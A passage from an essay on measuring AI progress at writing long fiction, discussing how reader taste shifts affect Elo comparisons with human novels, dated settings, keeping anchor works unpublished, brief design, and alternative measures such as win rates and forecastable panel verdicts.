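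Human anchors alone don't protect a fiction test from changes in taste. Suppose a 2026 model wins 40% of its comparisons with the human works and a 2028 model wins 60%, a gain of 141 Elo points. If the 2028 panel also reads the older model's books, it may prefer them to the human works only 30% of the time, perhaps because readers have grown tired of that model's style. Judged by the 2028 panel alone, the gain would then be 218 points. The second figure is the better measure of progress because the same people read everything. To get it, the organiser would have to keep old AI novels as anchors too, pay each new panel to read them, and recalculate the whole trend after each round.

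Contemporary settings would also be a problem because they become dated. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has since passed, such as one asking for a forecast of the energy market in the first half of 2025. If a brief called for a novel set in the present, a judge in 2030 could easily tell which book a human wrote in 2026 and which one a model had just written. Historical settings would avoid this.

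The anchors would also have to stay unpublished, or later models might train on them. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private for this reason. A freelancer may not mind what happens to an old floor plan, but a novelist would probably want a good deal of money to leave a finished novel unpublished for several years.

### Briefs that favour one side

The way the brief is written can affect the result. If the organiser buys a finished novel and derives the brief from it, the human book will fit perfectly, while the model has to carry out someone else's plan. But a detailed brief also helps the model by supplying much of the story it would otherwise have to invent.

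In GDPval, GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Fiction may differ, because a vague brief lets a novelist choose the subject and gives a model little to misunderstand. The organiser should write the briefs before anyone starts work, include both short and detailed ones, and report the results for each kind separately. Writers should also be able to choose a brief from a list, because a novelist who spends six months on a subject they dislike is a weak baseline.

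### Measures that need fewer assumptions

Researchers could learn a lot without combining everything into one horizon. They could, for example, separately track the parts of long fiction that can be checked, such as contradictions per 10,000 words and whether a book follows its brief. Based on the results of Spangher and colleagues, the coherence of an invented world may also become checkable as models improve, while human readers would still have to judge comic voice for now. These trends would show which faults were disappearing, but a book without those faults could still be boring.

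For overall quality, the organiser could report the share of comparisons a model wins at each fixed length, separately for stories, novellas and novels. Mertens and colleagues and the Center for AI Safety already prefer a similar approach for other kinds of work. It doesn't require longer works to be harder, and it can be used even if the curve is flat. A six-point bias would still be a problem, but it wouldn't be converted into a fourfold difference in hours.

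Nguyen and Fithian instead suggest plotting a model's estimated ability without converting it into human time. For METR's software tasks, the resulting trend almost exactly matched METR's own once the scales were aligned. Hours make the result easier to understand but aren't needed to measure improvement.

Forecasters could also predict the verdict of a particular panel on a particular date, such as whether, by 1 December 2028, 11 named readers will prefer a model's novel to the human one in at least 15 of 30 pairs. Any taste the readers share would then be part of what forecasters have to predict, not an error. Random mistakes would still matter, but forecasters could allow for them. If the judges were as accurate as in the earlier example and their errors were independent, a model with a true success rate of 30% would pass about 8% of the time, compared with 57% for a model at exact parity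 and 96% for one with a true rate of 70%.
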